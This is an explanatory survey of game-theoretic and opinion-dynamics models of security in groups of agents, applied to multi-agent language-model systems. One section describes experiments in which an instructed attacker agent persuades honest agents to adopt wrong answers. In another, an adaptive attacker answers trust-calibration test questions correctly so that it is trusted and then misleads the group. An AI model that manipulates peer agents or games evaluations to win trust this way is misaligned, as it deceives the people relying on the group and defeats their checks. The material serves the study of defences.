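This result depends on the assumption that a second failure adds nothing to the damage of the first. If losses added up, two airlines that did not screen would each expect to lose 300. Screening would then be the better choice even if the other airline did not screen, at 285, and the bad equilibrium would disappear. The assumption suits a plane, which can be destroyed only once, and perhaps an AI agent guarding a single secret. It is a poor fit for an agent that makes another wrong payment each time someone deceives it.

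### Larger groups and ways out

Unlike a bomb, which destroys one plane, a computer virus can infect every machine on a network. Kunreuther and Heal show that each additional unprotected machine on such a network makes protection less worthwhile for the owners of the others. If none of the other *n* − 1 machines is protected, protection is worth *pL*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹ to an owner who buys it. With the airlines' figures, this is 180 in a group of two, about 77 in a group of ten and 27 in a group of twenty. In a group of ten, each owner's expected cost is about 690 if nobody buys protection and 185 if everyone does, but an owner who bought it alone would face about 798. For airlines, the value stays near 181 however many there are, because each dangerous bag can reach only one other plane.

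A few early buyers can sometimes lead everyone else to buy, a process called tipping. If the safeguard costs 100 instead of 185, each of the ten owners does better to buy it once three others have. Persuading three owners is then enough to make the other seven follow. At 185, an owner will buy only if all nine others do. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions for tipping when the agents differ.

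A regulator could instead fine anyone who goes without protection. For the two airlines, a fine of just over 5 makes screening the better choice whatever the other does, so neither has to pay it. Making each airline liable for the damage it passes on would also work in theory, but Kunreuther and Heal point out that the cause is hard to trace. Investigators of the 1988 Lockerbie bombing needed many months to establish which bag had destroyed the plane and where it came from.

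They also suggest that airlines could refuse transferred bags from any airline that does not screen. Like tit-for-tat, this makes cooperation conditional and gives the other airline a reason to start screening. But while the refusal lasts, the airlines lose each other's connecting passengers.

### The inoculation game and the price of anarchy

Some safeguards also block infection from neighbours, which reverses the incentive. One agent's protection then makes protection less attractive to the others, and the danger is that agents rely on each other to pay. Kunreuther and Heal observe that if everyone else is vaccinated against a disease that spreads only between people, the last person has no reason to get the vaccine.

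Aspnes, Chang and Yampolskiy modelled the choice to buy protection as a game on a network. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) uses a version in which each of *n* nodes either pays 1 for complete immunity or risks a loss of *L*. A virus then starts at a random node and spreads to every unprotected node it can reach without passing through a protected one. A node in a connected unprotected group of size *k* catches the virus with probability *k*/*n*, so its expected loss is *Lk*/*n*. The node gains by buying protection if *k* is larger than *n*/*L*.

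The price of anarchy measures how much a group loses when its members choose selfishly. It is the total cost of the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the total cost of the best joint plan.

An example is a network of 100 nodes in which a hub is linked to the other 99, there are no other links, and *L* is 2. The total cost is lowest when only the hub is protected. The hub pays 1 and each outer node has an expected loss of 0.02, for a total of 2.98. But there is also an equilibrium in which 50 outer nodes buy protection and the hub and the other 49 do not. Each unprotected node has an expected loss of 2 × 50/100 = 1, exactly the price of protection, so it gains nothing by buying it. A protected node that gave up its protection would join a connected group of 51 unprotected nodes and expect to lose 1.02, so it would be worse off. The total cost in this equilibrium is 100, and the price of anarchy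 is about 34.

In this example the best plan is also an equilibrium, because an unprotected hub would expect to lose 2. The group can still get stuck in the bad equilibrium, where the hub gains nothing by paying for protection that would mostly benefit others.

The price of anarchy depends heavily on the shape of the network. DiCicco, Poskanzer and Reichman (2023), in *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs*, note that it can grow in proportion to *n*, as it does in a network with a hub. They prove that it grows no faster than √(*n*Δ), where Δ is the largest number of neighbours that any node has. If no node has more than four neighbours, it therefore grows no faster than √*n*. Collins (2011), in *Cost Sharing in the Aspnes Inoculation Model*, shows that sharing costs can reduce the cost of the best equilibrium by a factor that grows with √*n*.

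### The price of malice

Moscibroda and colleagues add malicious players, who want to raise everyone else's costs and falsely claim to have protection. The price of malice is the price of anarchy with a given number of malicious players divided by the price of anarchy with none, counting only the selfish players' costs.

The effect depends on whether the selfish players know about the liars. Suppose 10,000 nodes form a square grid of 100 columns, protection costs 1, infection costs 100, and every second column is protected. Each unprotected column is a separate group of 100 nodes, so each of its members expects to lose 1. The total cost is 10,000, and this is an equilibrium. If one node in each of nine consecutive protected columns is a liar, ten unprotected columns become a single group of 1,009 nodes, whose honest members each expect to lose about 10 instead of 1. The total cost rises to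 about 19,100, and the selfish players don't react because they don't know about the liars. With 100 liars, enough to connect all the unprotected columns, the total reaches about 260,000.

Moscibroda and colleagues then consider selfish players who know how many liars there are but not where they are. They assume each player is extremely cautious and prepares for the worst arrangement of liars for itself. With 100 liars in the grid, every honest node now buys protection. The total cost is 9,900, or 1 per honest node, the same average as without liars.

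They suggest that such fear might even leave a group better off than it would be with no malicious players, because frightened players buy protection that also benefits their neighbours. They call this possible gain the Fear Factor and prove that fear cannot improve the result by a factor of more than about 27, but they do not prove that any improvement occurs.

The same caution can also undo a good arrangement. Suppose one of the 100 nodes in the hub network is a liar, and the others do not know which. An outer node that prepares for the worst must assume that the hub is lying, however unlikely that is, and that the virus could therefore reach every unprotected node. Having only the hub pay is then no longer an equilibrium. About half of the outer nodes buy protection as well, and the cheapest equilibrium costs about 51 instead of 3, even if the hub is honest. If each outer node instead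 treated the other 99 as equally likely to be the liar, it would expect to lose only 0.04 by relying on the hub, and having only the hub pay would still be an equilibrium.

### How malicious players can help without causing fear

In *Congestion Games with Malicious Players*, Babaioff, Kleinberg and Papadimitriou (2008) criticise this use of extreme caution because each selfish player in effect believes that all the attackers are targeting it. They also object that the price of malice compares two worst cases that may come from different networks, so their own measure compares the same game with and without malice. They too find that malicious players can improve the result, through a mechanism other than fear, and call this the "windfall of malice".

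One example is a road network in which drivers choose the fastest route. The main route crosses an entry road, one of two middle roads and an exit road, all of which slow down as traffic increases. Two bypasses, each with a fixed delay of 1, replace either the entry and middle roads or the middle and exit roads. In the simplest version, the delay on the entry and exit roads is half the traffic they carry, and the delay on a middle road equals its traffic. With one unit of traffic, every driver takes the main route, splitting evenly between the middle roads, and the trip takes 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5. A route with a bypass would also take 1.5, so nobody switches. The best joint plan would send two thirds of the drivers over the bypasses and cut the average delay to about 1.17.

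Now suppose that a tenth of the traffic becomes malicious and tries to delay the others as much as possible. It follows a winding path that uses the entry road, the exit road and both middle roads. The middle roads slow down, so some ordinary drivers switch to the bypasses. Each driver who switches stops using either the entry road or the exit road. Traffic on those two roads falls by about 3%, and the ordinary drivers' delay falls from 1.5 to about 1.48. The attack has moved the selfish drivers slightly closer to the plan they should have agreed on. The gain can be much larger if delays rise more steeply with traffic.

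Whether malicious traffic helps other traffic depends on the network's layout. Babaioff and colleagues also describe a network of parallel routes with one long path that crosses all of them. With ten routes and delays proportional to traffic, making 1% of the traffic malicious increases everyone else's delay by 9%.

### Banks that fail together

Agents can endanger the group even if no harm passes between them, because they may all choose the same protection. Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011) reports on a model of bank failure by Nicholas Beale, David Rand, Martin Nowak and colleagues, published as *Individual Versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. The dilemma is that making each bank safer may make the financial system more dangerous. A bank lowers its own risk by spreading its money over many assets, but if every bank does this, they all hold much the same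 assets.

For example, suppose two banks can invest in the same two assets. Each asset independently loses 30% of its value with probability 9% and 70% with probability 1%, and a bank fails if it loses more than 20% of its money. If each bank puts all its money into a different asset, each fails with probability 10%, and both fail with probability 1%. If each bank instead splits its money evenly, it survives a 30% loss on one asset, which costs it only 15% of its money. It fails only if at least one asset loses 70% or both lose 30%, which happens with probability 2.8%. But because the banks now hold identical investments, they always fail together, so the probability that both fail rises from 1% to 2.8%.

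Diversifying cuts each bank's risk of failure from 10% to 2.8% but raises the risk that both fail together from 1% to 2.8%. If a joint failure does ten times as much damage as a single failure, diversified and specialised banks cause the same damage on average. If it does more, society is better off with specialised banks. Each bank still prefers to diversify whatever the other does, unless it has to bear part of the wider damage. A regulator who assesses banks one at a time would also approve of diversification, because it lowers each bank's own risk.

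### What carries over to software agents

None of these papers tests its model on AI agents, although Kunreuther and Heal apply theirs to computer networks in theory. Some of the assumptions seem reasonable for AI agents, since owners often choose safeguards separately and harm can travel along trusted links, as when one language model passes a malicious instruction to another. An agent can also claim a safeguard it lacks. The bank model may apply where many owners pick the same well-defended language model, since any remaining flaw would affect all their agents at once. But if one organisation runs every agent, it can impose the best joint plan, and the price of anarchy no longer matters.

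Other assumptions are harder to transfer. In the inoculation game the virus starts at random, but a deliberate attacker would choose the largest unprotected group, which gives its members a stronger reason to buy protection. These games also assume that protection is perfect and never harms a neighbour. A language model that resists manipulation by rejecting more messages is only partly protected, and some of the harm from rejecting sound advice falls on the agents that sent it. Owners who ignore that harm may use too much of this kind of protection, whereas players in the airline game can buy too little.

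## Mathematical models of groups with stubborn or faulty members

In the inoculation game, a node has either complete protection or none, but an agent can partly resist persuasion by moving only some of the way towards what others say. To study this, mathematicians and engineers give each member of a group a rule for updating its opinion, add a member that ignores the rule, and work out what opinions the group ends up with.

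### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published a widely used rule of this kind in 1990 to describe how people revise their opinions in discussion. Abedini and colleagues apply it to groups of language models. An agent's opinion might be the probability it gives to answer A. In each round, its new opinion is the sum of three terms:

- γ × its starting opinion
- (1 − γ)α × its own last opinion
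- (1 − γ)(1 − α) × the weighted average of its neighbours' last opinions

Here γ (gamma) is the agent's stubbornness, and α (alpha) is its peer resistance, or tendency to keep its current view. The weights in the average represent how much the agent trusts each neighbour, and they add up to 1. For example, if γ is 0.2 and α is 0.5, an agent that started at 0.9, is now at 0.7 and has neighbours with a weighted average of 0.2 moves to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.54.

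*Intransigence or compromise* (2026) sets out the standard form of the model, which has only two terms because an agent's last opinion can be part of the weighted average. If every agent can influence every other, directly or through other agents, and at least one agent has some stubbornness, all opinions settle, each at a weighted average of the starting opinions.

Once opinions have settled, an agent's last opinion and its new one are the same, so the three terms reduce to two:

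final opinion = (1 − ψ) × starting opinion + ψ × neighbours' average

ψ (psi) is the agent's peer pull, equal to (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α). For the agent above, it is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. If γ is 0, ψ is 1 for any α below 1, so an agent that changes its mind slowly but has no attachment to its starting opinion still ends up with whatever opinion its neighbours lead it to.

### How one stubborn agent captures a group

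Suppose every honest agent has a γ of 0 and the attacker never changes its opinion. Abedini and colleagues show that all the honest agents in a connected network end up with the attacker's opinion, however little weight they give it.

To see why, take the honest agent whose settled opinion is furthest from the attacker's. That opinion is an average of its neighbours' opinions, and none of them is further away, so all of them must be equally far away. The same argument applies to their neighbours, and so on through the network until it reaches the attacker, whose distance from its own opinion is zero. The distance must therefore be zero for everyone, so all the honest agents end up with the opinion of the attacker, the only member the others cannot influence.

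Peer resistance delays this but does not prevent it. Suppose the group is fully connected, and its honest members agree with each other and give the attacker a weight of 0.2. With an α of 0.5, they close a tenth of the gap between their position and the attacker's in each round, so about 35% of it remains after ten rounds. With an α of 0.9, about 82% remains. The delay is useful if the discussion is short.

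### Where the attacker sits

Stubborn honest agents (with γ above 0) keep some of their own view, so the final average is a weighted mix of starting opinions. Abedini and colleagues define the attacker's share as the weight of its starting opinion in that average. They compare a fully connected network with a star, in which a central hub exchanges messages with several outer members (leaves) that cannot receive messages from each other.

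In a group of six with one attacker, agents that can hear both the attacker and honest members give the attacker a weight of 0.2. With a peer pull of 0.8, the attacker's share of the group's average opinion is 83% when it is at the hub, 54% in a fully connected group and 40% when it is at a leaf. With a peer pull of 0.3, the shares are 42%, 23% and 19%. The share cannot fall below 17%, because the attacker's own opinion is one of the six being averaged.

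A hub attacker has the most influence because the leaves hear no one else, so all the weight they give to others' opinions goes to the attacker. An attacker in a fully connected group also reaches everyone directly, but the honest members influence one another too. A leaf attacker reaches only the hub, which mixes the attacker's opinion with its own and those of the other leaves before passing on the result.

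Adding honest agents helps much less against a hub attacker than against a leaf attacker or an attacker in a fully connected group. If agents trust all their neighbours equally, a hub attacker's share falls only to ψ as the group grows, while the share falls towards zero in the other two cases.

### What stubbornness costs the group

Suppose the five honest members of a fully connected group start with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 for the correct answer, and the attacker always reports 0. With a peer pull of 0.8, the honest members finish between 0.35 and 0.43, so all five give the correct answer a less than even chance. With a peer pull of 0.3, they finish between about 0.50 and 0.78, and all five still favour the correct answer.

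The stubborn group is safer but more divided. Every honest agent hears the same group average, so the final difference between any two is (1 − ψ) times their initial difference. With or without an attack, they keep 20% of their disagreement at a peer pull of 0.8 and 70% at 0.3. Without one, the five agents would average 0.7 at either setting, but the least confident member would rise from 0.5 to 0.66 in the open group and only to 0.56 in the stubborn one. Abedini and colleagues add that stubbornness increases an agent's influence on others, so a stubborn but incompetent member can pull the whole group towards its errors.

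Two other changes cut the attacker's share just as much in the model without preserving more disagreement.

| Fully connected group | Peer pull ψ | Agents | Weight on attacker | Attacker's share | Disagreement that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.8 | 6 | 0.2 | 54% | 20% |
| More stubborn | 0.3 | 6 | 0.2 | 23% | 70% |
| Larger | 0.8 | 19 | 0.056 | 22% | 20% |
| Less trust in the attacker | 0.8 | 6 | 0.02 | 23% | 20% |

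Enlarging the group means running 13 more agents, and lowering trust in the attacker requires someone to find out which member deserves less trust.

### Tests on language models

Abedini and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3-235B and Ministral-3-14B. Groups of four, six or eight copies of a model, including one attacker, discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds. A hundred questions tested everyday reasoning, and another hundred asked which software tool suited a request. The experimenters gave the attacker a randomly chosen wrong answer and told it to defend that answer as its own view. In every round, each agent reported a probability for each option.

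In one discussion, the user wanted to send a text message and check an account balance. All five honest agents first correctly chose a tool called "SMS_v2". The attacker, at a leaf of a star network, argued that this obvious name was a decoy and that the real messaging tool was "petFood". The hub agreed after one round, the other four agreed after the next, and the group stayed unanimous to the end.

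The experimenters measured how often honest agents who began with the correct answer ended with a wrong one, using only questions that all the honest agents got right when there was no attacker. In groups of six, this happened 65% of the time with the attacker at the hub, 33% in fully connected groups and 24% with the attacker at a leaf, an order that matches the theory. Larger groups generally resisted better, but the extra members could not make up for an attacker's position at the hub.

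Instructing agents to be less agreeable had mixed effects. With a hub attacker, highly agreeable copies of GPT-OSS-120B gave in more than 90% of the time, while moderately agreeable ones gave in 15–31% of the time. In fully connected groups, the highly agreeable copies gave in less often (2–8%) than the moderately agreeable ones (10–18%). GPT-5 mini showed the same reversal, which the Friedkin–Johnsen model does not predict. This may be because agreeable agents follow the majority, which starts out correct in a fully connected group. The caption to these results labels the trait stubbornness, but the prompts and the attacker's settings indicate that it is agreeableness.

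Making the honest agents more persuasive reduced successful attacks more consistently. In the model, this corresponds to honest members trusting each other more and the attacker less. But it also helped when the attacker was at the hub and the honest agents could not hear each other, so the instruction seems to have made them firmer too.

### How well the equations describe the discussions

Abedini and colleagues fitted the Friedkin–Johnsen equations to the probabilities the agents had reported; the agents did not use the equations themselves. R², the proportion of the variation that a model accounts for, ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 over whole discussions. It ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 when they fitted only the opening answers and the first seven rounds and then predicted the last three. Some of this fit may come from the prompts, which told highly agreeable agents to shift their beliefs by 70–80%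 when a colleague gave any reason at all, and so came close to telling them to follow the equations.

A high R² is also easier to reach when opinions change little, because even a forecast of no change would do well. Pokharel and Dantu (2026) therefore tested how well the model predicts the changes between rounds in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*. They had three language models discuss medical diagnoses in groups of three, with no attacker. The Friedkin–Johnsen model accounted for 30–37% of the variation in the discussions used to fit it, but only 4–12% in new discussions of the same cases. The two papers do not directly contradict each other, because they measure different things and the attacker in the first pushes everyone in a consistent direction. But the high figures in the first paper do not show that the model can predict how a new discussion will go.

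Pokharel and Dantu also give an example in which the agents became more confident in the correct diagnosis, COVID, than any of them had been at the start. The Friedkin–Johnsen model rules this out because it averages starting opinions, and an average cannot fall outside the range of those opinions. Pokharel and Dantu suggest that each agent has a hidden internal belief that keeps influencing its stated opinion. Adding this belief to the model raised R² in new discussions from about 0.05 to 0.44 for Llama-3.1-70B, but made the predictions much worse for gpt-oss-20b. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) likewise reports biases in language models that do not depend on their initial opinions.

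*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) points out that a group with fixed Friedkin–Johnsen parameters only computes a weighted average of its members' initial beliefs. If real discussions can improve on that average by producing new arguments, then agents that refuse to listen lose more than the Friedkin–Johnsen model suggests. But some stubbornness can help even without an attacker. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), easily swayed groups amplified small distortions in how models express and read opinions until they reached a confidently wrong consensus. Groups whose members stayed attached to their initial opinions drifted much less.

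### Adjusting trust to performance

Abedini and colleagues have the system's owner test the agents on questions with known answers, to reduce trust in the attacker without making every agent stubborn. The owner scores each agent on the answer it gives before any discussion, attaches this trust score to its messages, and tells the other agents to follow their most trusted peers instead of the majority.

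In the warm-up version, the agents answer ten test questions and the owner then permanently sets their trust scores. Each score is the square of the agent's accuracy, so 80% accuracy gives a score of 0.64. In the sparse version, each agent starts at 0.5 and the owner updates the scores on a random fifth of the later questions. A combined version uses a warm-up followed by sparse updates. The table shows how often attacks succeeded. A "fixed" attacker always argues for wrong answers, while an "adaptive" one answers the warm-up questions correctly to gain trust.

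| Model | No defence | Sparse, fixed attacker | Warm-up, fixed attacker | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Combined, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Against a fixed attacker, the warm-up version worked for all five models and the sparse version for four. An adaptive attacker exploited the warm-up version by answering every test question correctly. This earned it a trust score of 1, higher than that of any honest agent that made a mistake, and the other agents then had instructions from the owner to follow it. GPT-OSS-120B, which had been the hardest model to mislead without a defence, became the easiest to mislead under this attack.

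The combined version undid most of the damage, and Abedini and colleagues describe it as an effective countermeasure, but three of the five models were still misled more often than with no defence. They regard their adaptive attacker as a worst case because it knows which questions are tests. They also acknowledge that an attacker might lie only about a few decisions that the test questions do not cover.

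The defence needs a central owner and a supply of questions with known answers, which an open network of agents from different owners may not have. The experimenters tested it at only one setting of the agents' stubbornness and persuasiveness. They measured successful attacks but did not measure how well a group without an attacker performs when its members defer to whoever has the highest score.

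### Trimming extreme values

Engineers study a similar problem in networks of computers that must agree on a number, such as a temperature estimate or a setting for shared equipment. In *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes*, Sundaram and Gharesifard (2016) consider nodes that each assign a private penalty to every possible value and must find the value with the lowest average penalty. In the usual method, each node repeatedly averages its own value with its neighbours' and then takes a small step that lowers its own penalty. The steps shrink over time so that the nodes can agree.

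If a single faulty node never changes its value, all the other nodes eventually converge to that value, provided its influence can reach them. Each honest node also adjusts its value toward its own objective, but these adjustments shrink with the step size, while the faulty node's influence stays constant.

Sundaram and Gharesifard protect nodes by having them discard extreme values. If a node may have up to F faulty neighbours, it ignores the F highest values above its own and the F lowest below its own, and averages the rest with its own. Suppose F is 1, a node's own value is 20, and its neighbours report 18, 19, 21, 22 and 90. A plain average would move it to about 31.7. After discarding 18 and 90, it moves to 20.5.

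The node can do this without identifying the faulty neighbour. If the faulty neighbour reports an extreme value, the node discards it. If the value survives, it lies within the range of the honest values, including the node's own, so it has no more effect than some mixture of honest values would have had. But because trimming removes unusual values whether or not they are false, the node also discarded an honest report of 18, and it would have discarded honest reports even if no neighbour were faulty.

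Trimming can stop honest nodes from agreeing. Suppose two groups of four nodes are fully connected internally, and each node has one link to the other group. Every node in one group starts at 0 and every node in the other at 10. If the nodes only average, they converge to 5. If they trim with F set to 1, each node discards the value from its one neighbour in the other group as an outlier, and the groups stay at 0 and 10 forever, although no node is faulty.

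Trimming therefore needs a well-connected network. Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that the honest nodes will agree if, for any two non-overlapping groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with 2F + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. This holds even if faulty nodes send different values to different neighbours. A fully connected network needs five members to meet this condition when F is 1, and nine when F is 2. A star, the layout in which a captured hub does the most harm, never meets it. Trimming fails there because a leaf always discards the hub's value if it differs from the leaf's own.

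### Why a method that always finds the best answer can be steered

Under the right conditions, trimming guarantees that the honest nodes end up within the range of their individual best values, but not that they reach the lowest total cost. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) calls this loss of optimality the price of resilience, and notes that the nodes may also keep moving within the range instead of settling on one value.

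Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that any method that always finds the best value when all nodes are honest also lets a single adversary steer the group to any value it chooses without being detected. A method that prevents this must therefore sometimes miss the best value even when all nodes are honest.

In the proof, the adversary follows the method and lies only about its own costs. Suppose six warehouses along a road are choosing a site for a shared depot. Five are at kilometres 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, and each pays 1 for every kilometre between it and the depot. The sixth wants the depot at kilometre 100, so it behaves like a warehouse there that makes six times as many deliveries and pays 6 per kilometre. Moving the depot one kilometre closer to 100 then appears to save the sixth warehouse 6 and costs the others at most 5 in total. Kilometre 100 therefore appears to be the best site, and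 a method that always finds the best site must choose it.

An honest warehouse with that many deliveries would have sent exactly the same messages, so no test of the messages can distinguish the two cases, and the method has to treat them alike. The general proof uses the same idea. For any target, the adversary picks a cost function whose slope at the target cancels the sum of the other nodes' slopes there. The proof assumes that a node could really have any convex cost function (one that never bends downwards) with a limited slope.

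The warehouses could protect themselves by capping the costs they count for each warehouse at 1 per kilometre. With the sixth warehouse claiming to be at kilometre 100, the depot would go somewhere between kilometres 30 and 40, and no other claim from that warehouse could move it outside kilometres 20 to 40. If the claim was false, the cap could cut the others' total costs from 350, with the depot at kilometre 100, to 60, with it at kilometre 30. If the claim was true, kilometre 100 was the best site, and the cap raises the group's total costs from 350 to at least 430. To avoid both errors, the group needs evidence beyond the messages, such as delivery records.

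### Sound inquirers and sound groups

The obstinate members in these models are attackers or faulty machines. Philosophers of science, including Karl Popper and Paul Feyerabend, have argued that obstinate members can also help a group, because someone who refuses to abandon an unpopular theory may keep the community from dropping it too soon. *The Independence Thesis* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2011) examines the general claim that rational individuals can form irrational groups and that irrational individuals can form rational ones.

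In their model, scientists repeatedly choose among a fixed set of actions, such as testing one of several theories or treatments. Results vary by chance, and each scientist sees their own results and those of their neighbours in a connected network. A method is sound if the probability of choosing a best action approaches 1 as inquiry continues. This criterion does not measure how fast scientists learn.

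Some methods work for a lone scientist but not for a group. Suppose a scientist usually chooses whatever has worked best so far, but in round *n* tries a random action with probability 1/*n*. These probabilities add up to infinity, so the scientist never stops experimenting and eventually finds the best action. Now suppose scientists experiment less when they see more evidence from others, so that each member of a pair tries a random action with probability 1/*n*². These probabilities add up to only about 1.6, so each scientist will probably make just a few random trials. Because each relies on the other's evidence, neither gathers enough, and an unlucky early result can lead both to abandon the best action forever.

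Other methods can fail for an individual but succeed for a group. Suppose each scientist has a favourite action, tries it with probability 1/*n* in round *n*, and otherwise chooses whatever has worked best so far. A lone scientist may never try the best action. But if every action is someone's favourite, every action gets a fair trial, and news of the best one spreads through the network. These scientists are more open than the stubborn agents in the Friedkin–Johnsen model because they adopt another action when the evidence supports it, even though they keep testing their favourite. But if the only scientist who favours the best action leaves, the others may never discover it.

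Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also consider a stricter standard for individuals, under which a method must succeed in any network, even among neighbours who always choose badly. A simple form of reinforcement learning fails this standard. The learner chooses each action with probability proportional to the total payoff it has seen from that action, including its neighbours' payoffs. Suppose the better of two actions pays 9 on average and the worse pays 3, and the learner has one neighbour, who always chooses the worse action. If the learner chooses the better action in a share *x* of rounds, each round adds on average 9*x* to that action's total and 3(1 − *x*) + 3 to the other's. These amounts are equal when *x* = 1/2, so the learner chooses the better action only half the time, whereas alone it would eventually choose that action almost always.

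Any collection of methods that meet the stricter standard also makes a sound group. The ability to learn well among bad neighbours is therefore a kind of robustness that carries over from individuals to groups. The converse fails, since the scientists with favourites can form a sound group without being individually sound. The model assumes that all scientists report their results truthfully, so a bad neighbour can waste effort but cannot invent data.

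Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, accept that individual and group rationality are independent in theory, but doubt claims that a real group succeeded because its members were irrational. One of their examples is the information cascade, in which people follow earlier choices instead of their own evidence. They argue that this is better understood as cooperation in inquiry. The scientists with favourite theories might be seen similarly. Testing an unpopular theory looks irrational if a scientist aims only to choose well as an individual, but it is a sensible contribution if the group has divided the work.

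## Simulations of learning agents in games

In the models above, the modeller chooses the rule each agent follows, whereas a reinforcement learning agent learns its own. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually adjusts its policy (its way of choosing actions) to earn more. Researchers can put several such agents in a game and see whether they learn to cooperate.

The result of a simulation depends partly on which partners the agents train with. Self-play tests agents with the partners they trained with, and cross-play tests them with partners that trained separately. A high score in self-play may only mean that the partners have adapted to each other's habits. Cross-play is the more realistic test for agents from different owners, which may have to work together the first time they meet.

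### Two fair outcomes and no agreement

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) used cross-play to study bargaining problems, in which several equilibria lie on the Pareto frontier and the players disagree about which is best. Its simplest example is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two players each choose a concert and get nothing unless they choose the same one. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

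| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A utilitarian agent maximises the sum of the payoffs, so it chooses Bach, where the sum is 5 instead of 4. An egalitarian agent maximises the smaller payoff, so it chooses Stravinsky, where the smaller payoff is 2 instead of 1. If a utilitarian agent plays an egalitarian one and neither changes, they go to different concerts every round and both get nothing.

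Each agent follows a principle that treats the two players alike, so neither is being selfish. Stastny and colleagues call this kind of conflict normative disagreement. Under a third principle, which maximises the product of the payoffs, the players choose the concert by tossing a coin that both can see. Their average payoffs are then 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone.

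Some bargaining problems are easier because impartial principles agree on them. If the payoffs to players 1 and 2 are 3 and 2 at one concert and 2 and 3 at the other, a fair coin toss is acceptable under every impartial principle and gives each player 2.5 on average. If the payoffs are 15 and 10 at one concert and 1 and 11 at the other, player 2 prefers the second concert, but no impartial principle ranks it above the first.

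Stastny and colleagues trained agents in four repeated games. The prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game are social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a player earns 1 for picking up any coin but loses 2 when the other player picks up a coin of the first player's colour. The other two games, asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky and a new coin game, are bargaining problems. In the new game, the players can collect a "cooperation" coin only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more. Each player can also collect "disagreement" coins of its own colour without the other's help.

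Lerer and Peysakhovich published one of the training methods, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), in 2017. An amTFT agent learns a cooperative policy and a punishment policy, and switches to the second when it detects that its partner is defecting. In a version by Stastny and colleagues, the designer chooses the principle that defines cooperation.

In the social dilemmas, agents typically cooperated in both self-play and cross-play. In the bargaining problems, cross-play scores fell slightly when the agents shared a principle and steeply when they did not. The next table gives cross-play scores for amTFT agents in the new coin game. A score of 1 means the outcome is the best possible under at least one of the principles, and 0 means cooperation failed. The "inequity-averse" principle adds up the rewards and subtracts a penalty for inequality.

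| One player's principle | Other player utilitarian | Other player inequity-averse | Other player accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The same clash of principles gives 0.12 with one assignment of roles and 0.92 with the roles reversed, probably because only the player who gains less from the cooperation coin has a reason to seek compensation. If that player is inequity-averse, it sometimes takes a disagreement coin to even out the gains, which a utilitarian partner mistakes for defection and punishes. If that player is utilitarian, it does not seek compensation, so its partner has nothing to punish.

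These experiments show what happens when agents hold different principles, but not how often training would produce such agents. In Bach or Stravinsky, some utilitarian agents learned to choose the egalitarian concert in self-play, and the experimenters discarded those runs. They also assumed that each agent knows the other's rewards, which separate owners may have reason to hide.

### Agents that can change their principle

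To resolve such disagreements, Stastny and colleagues designed a norm-adaptive agent, amTFT(W), where W is a set of acceptable principles. The agent starts with one principle from W and draws again if its partner seems to be following a different one. It punishes only behaviour that it classifies as defection, so it discriminates between a partner with a different idea of fairness and one that is cheating.

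If two agents both accept the utilitarian and egalitarian principles, and each draws one at random whenever they clash, their draws match half the time, so they fail once on average before they agree. In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the agents shared no principle. In the coin game, the worst pairing improved from 0.12 to 0.91 when the utilitarian player accepted both principles, and to 0.69 when the inequity-averse player did.

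A partner that refuses to change can exploit this flexibility. An agent that accepts both principles always ends up following the egalitarian one if its partner accepts only that one. The table shows the average payoffs in a long game of Bach or Stravinsky when each owner can deploy either a flexible agent or one that insists on its owner's preferred concert. It assumes that two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert, and ignores the rounds before they agree.

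| | Player 2 accepts either concert | Player 2 insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts either concert | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 insists on Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The owners are now playing a game of chicken. Each does better with a rigid agent if the other's agent is flexible, and with a flexible agent if the other's is rigid. If both deploy rigid agents, they get nothing. If player 1 stops insisting on Bach, its average payoff falls from 4 to 3 when its partner is flexible. Stastny and colleagues state that accepting more principles is at least a weak Pareto improvement (it leaves neither player worse off), but here that is true only if the partner is rigid.

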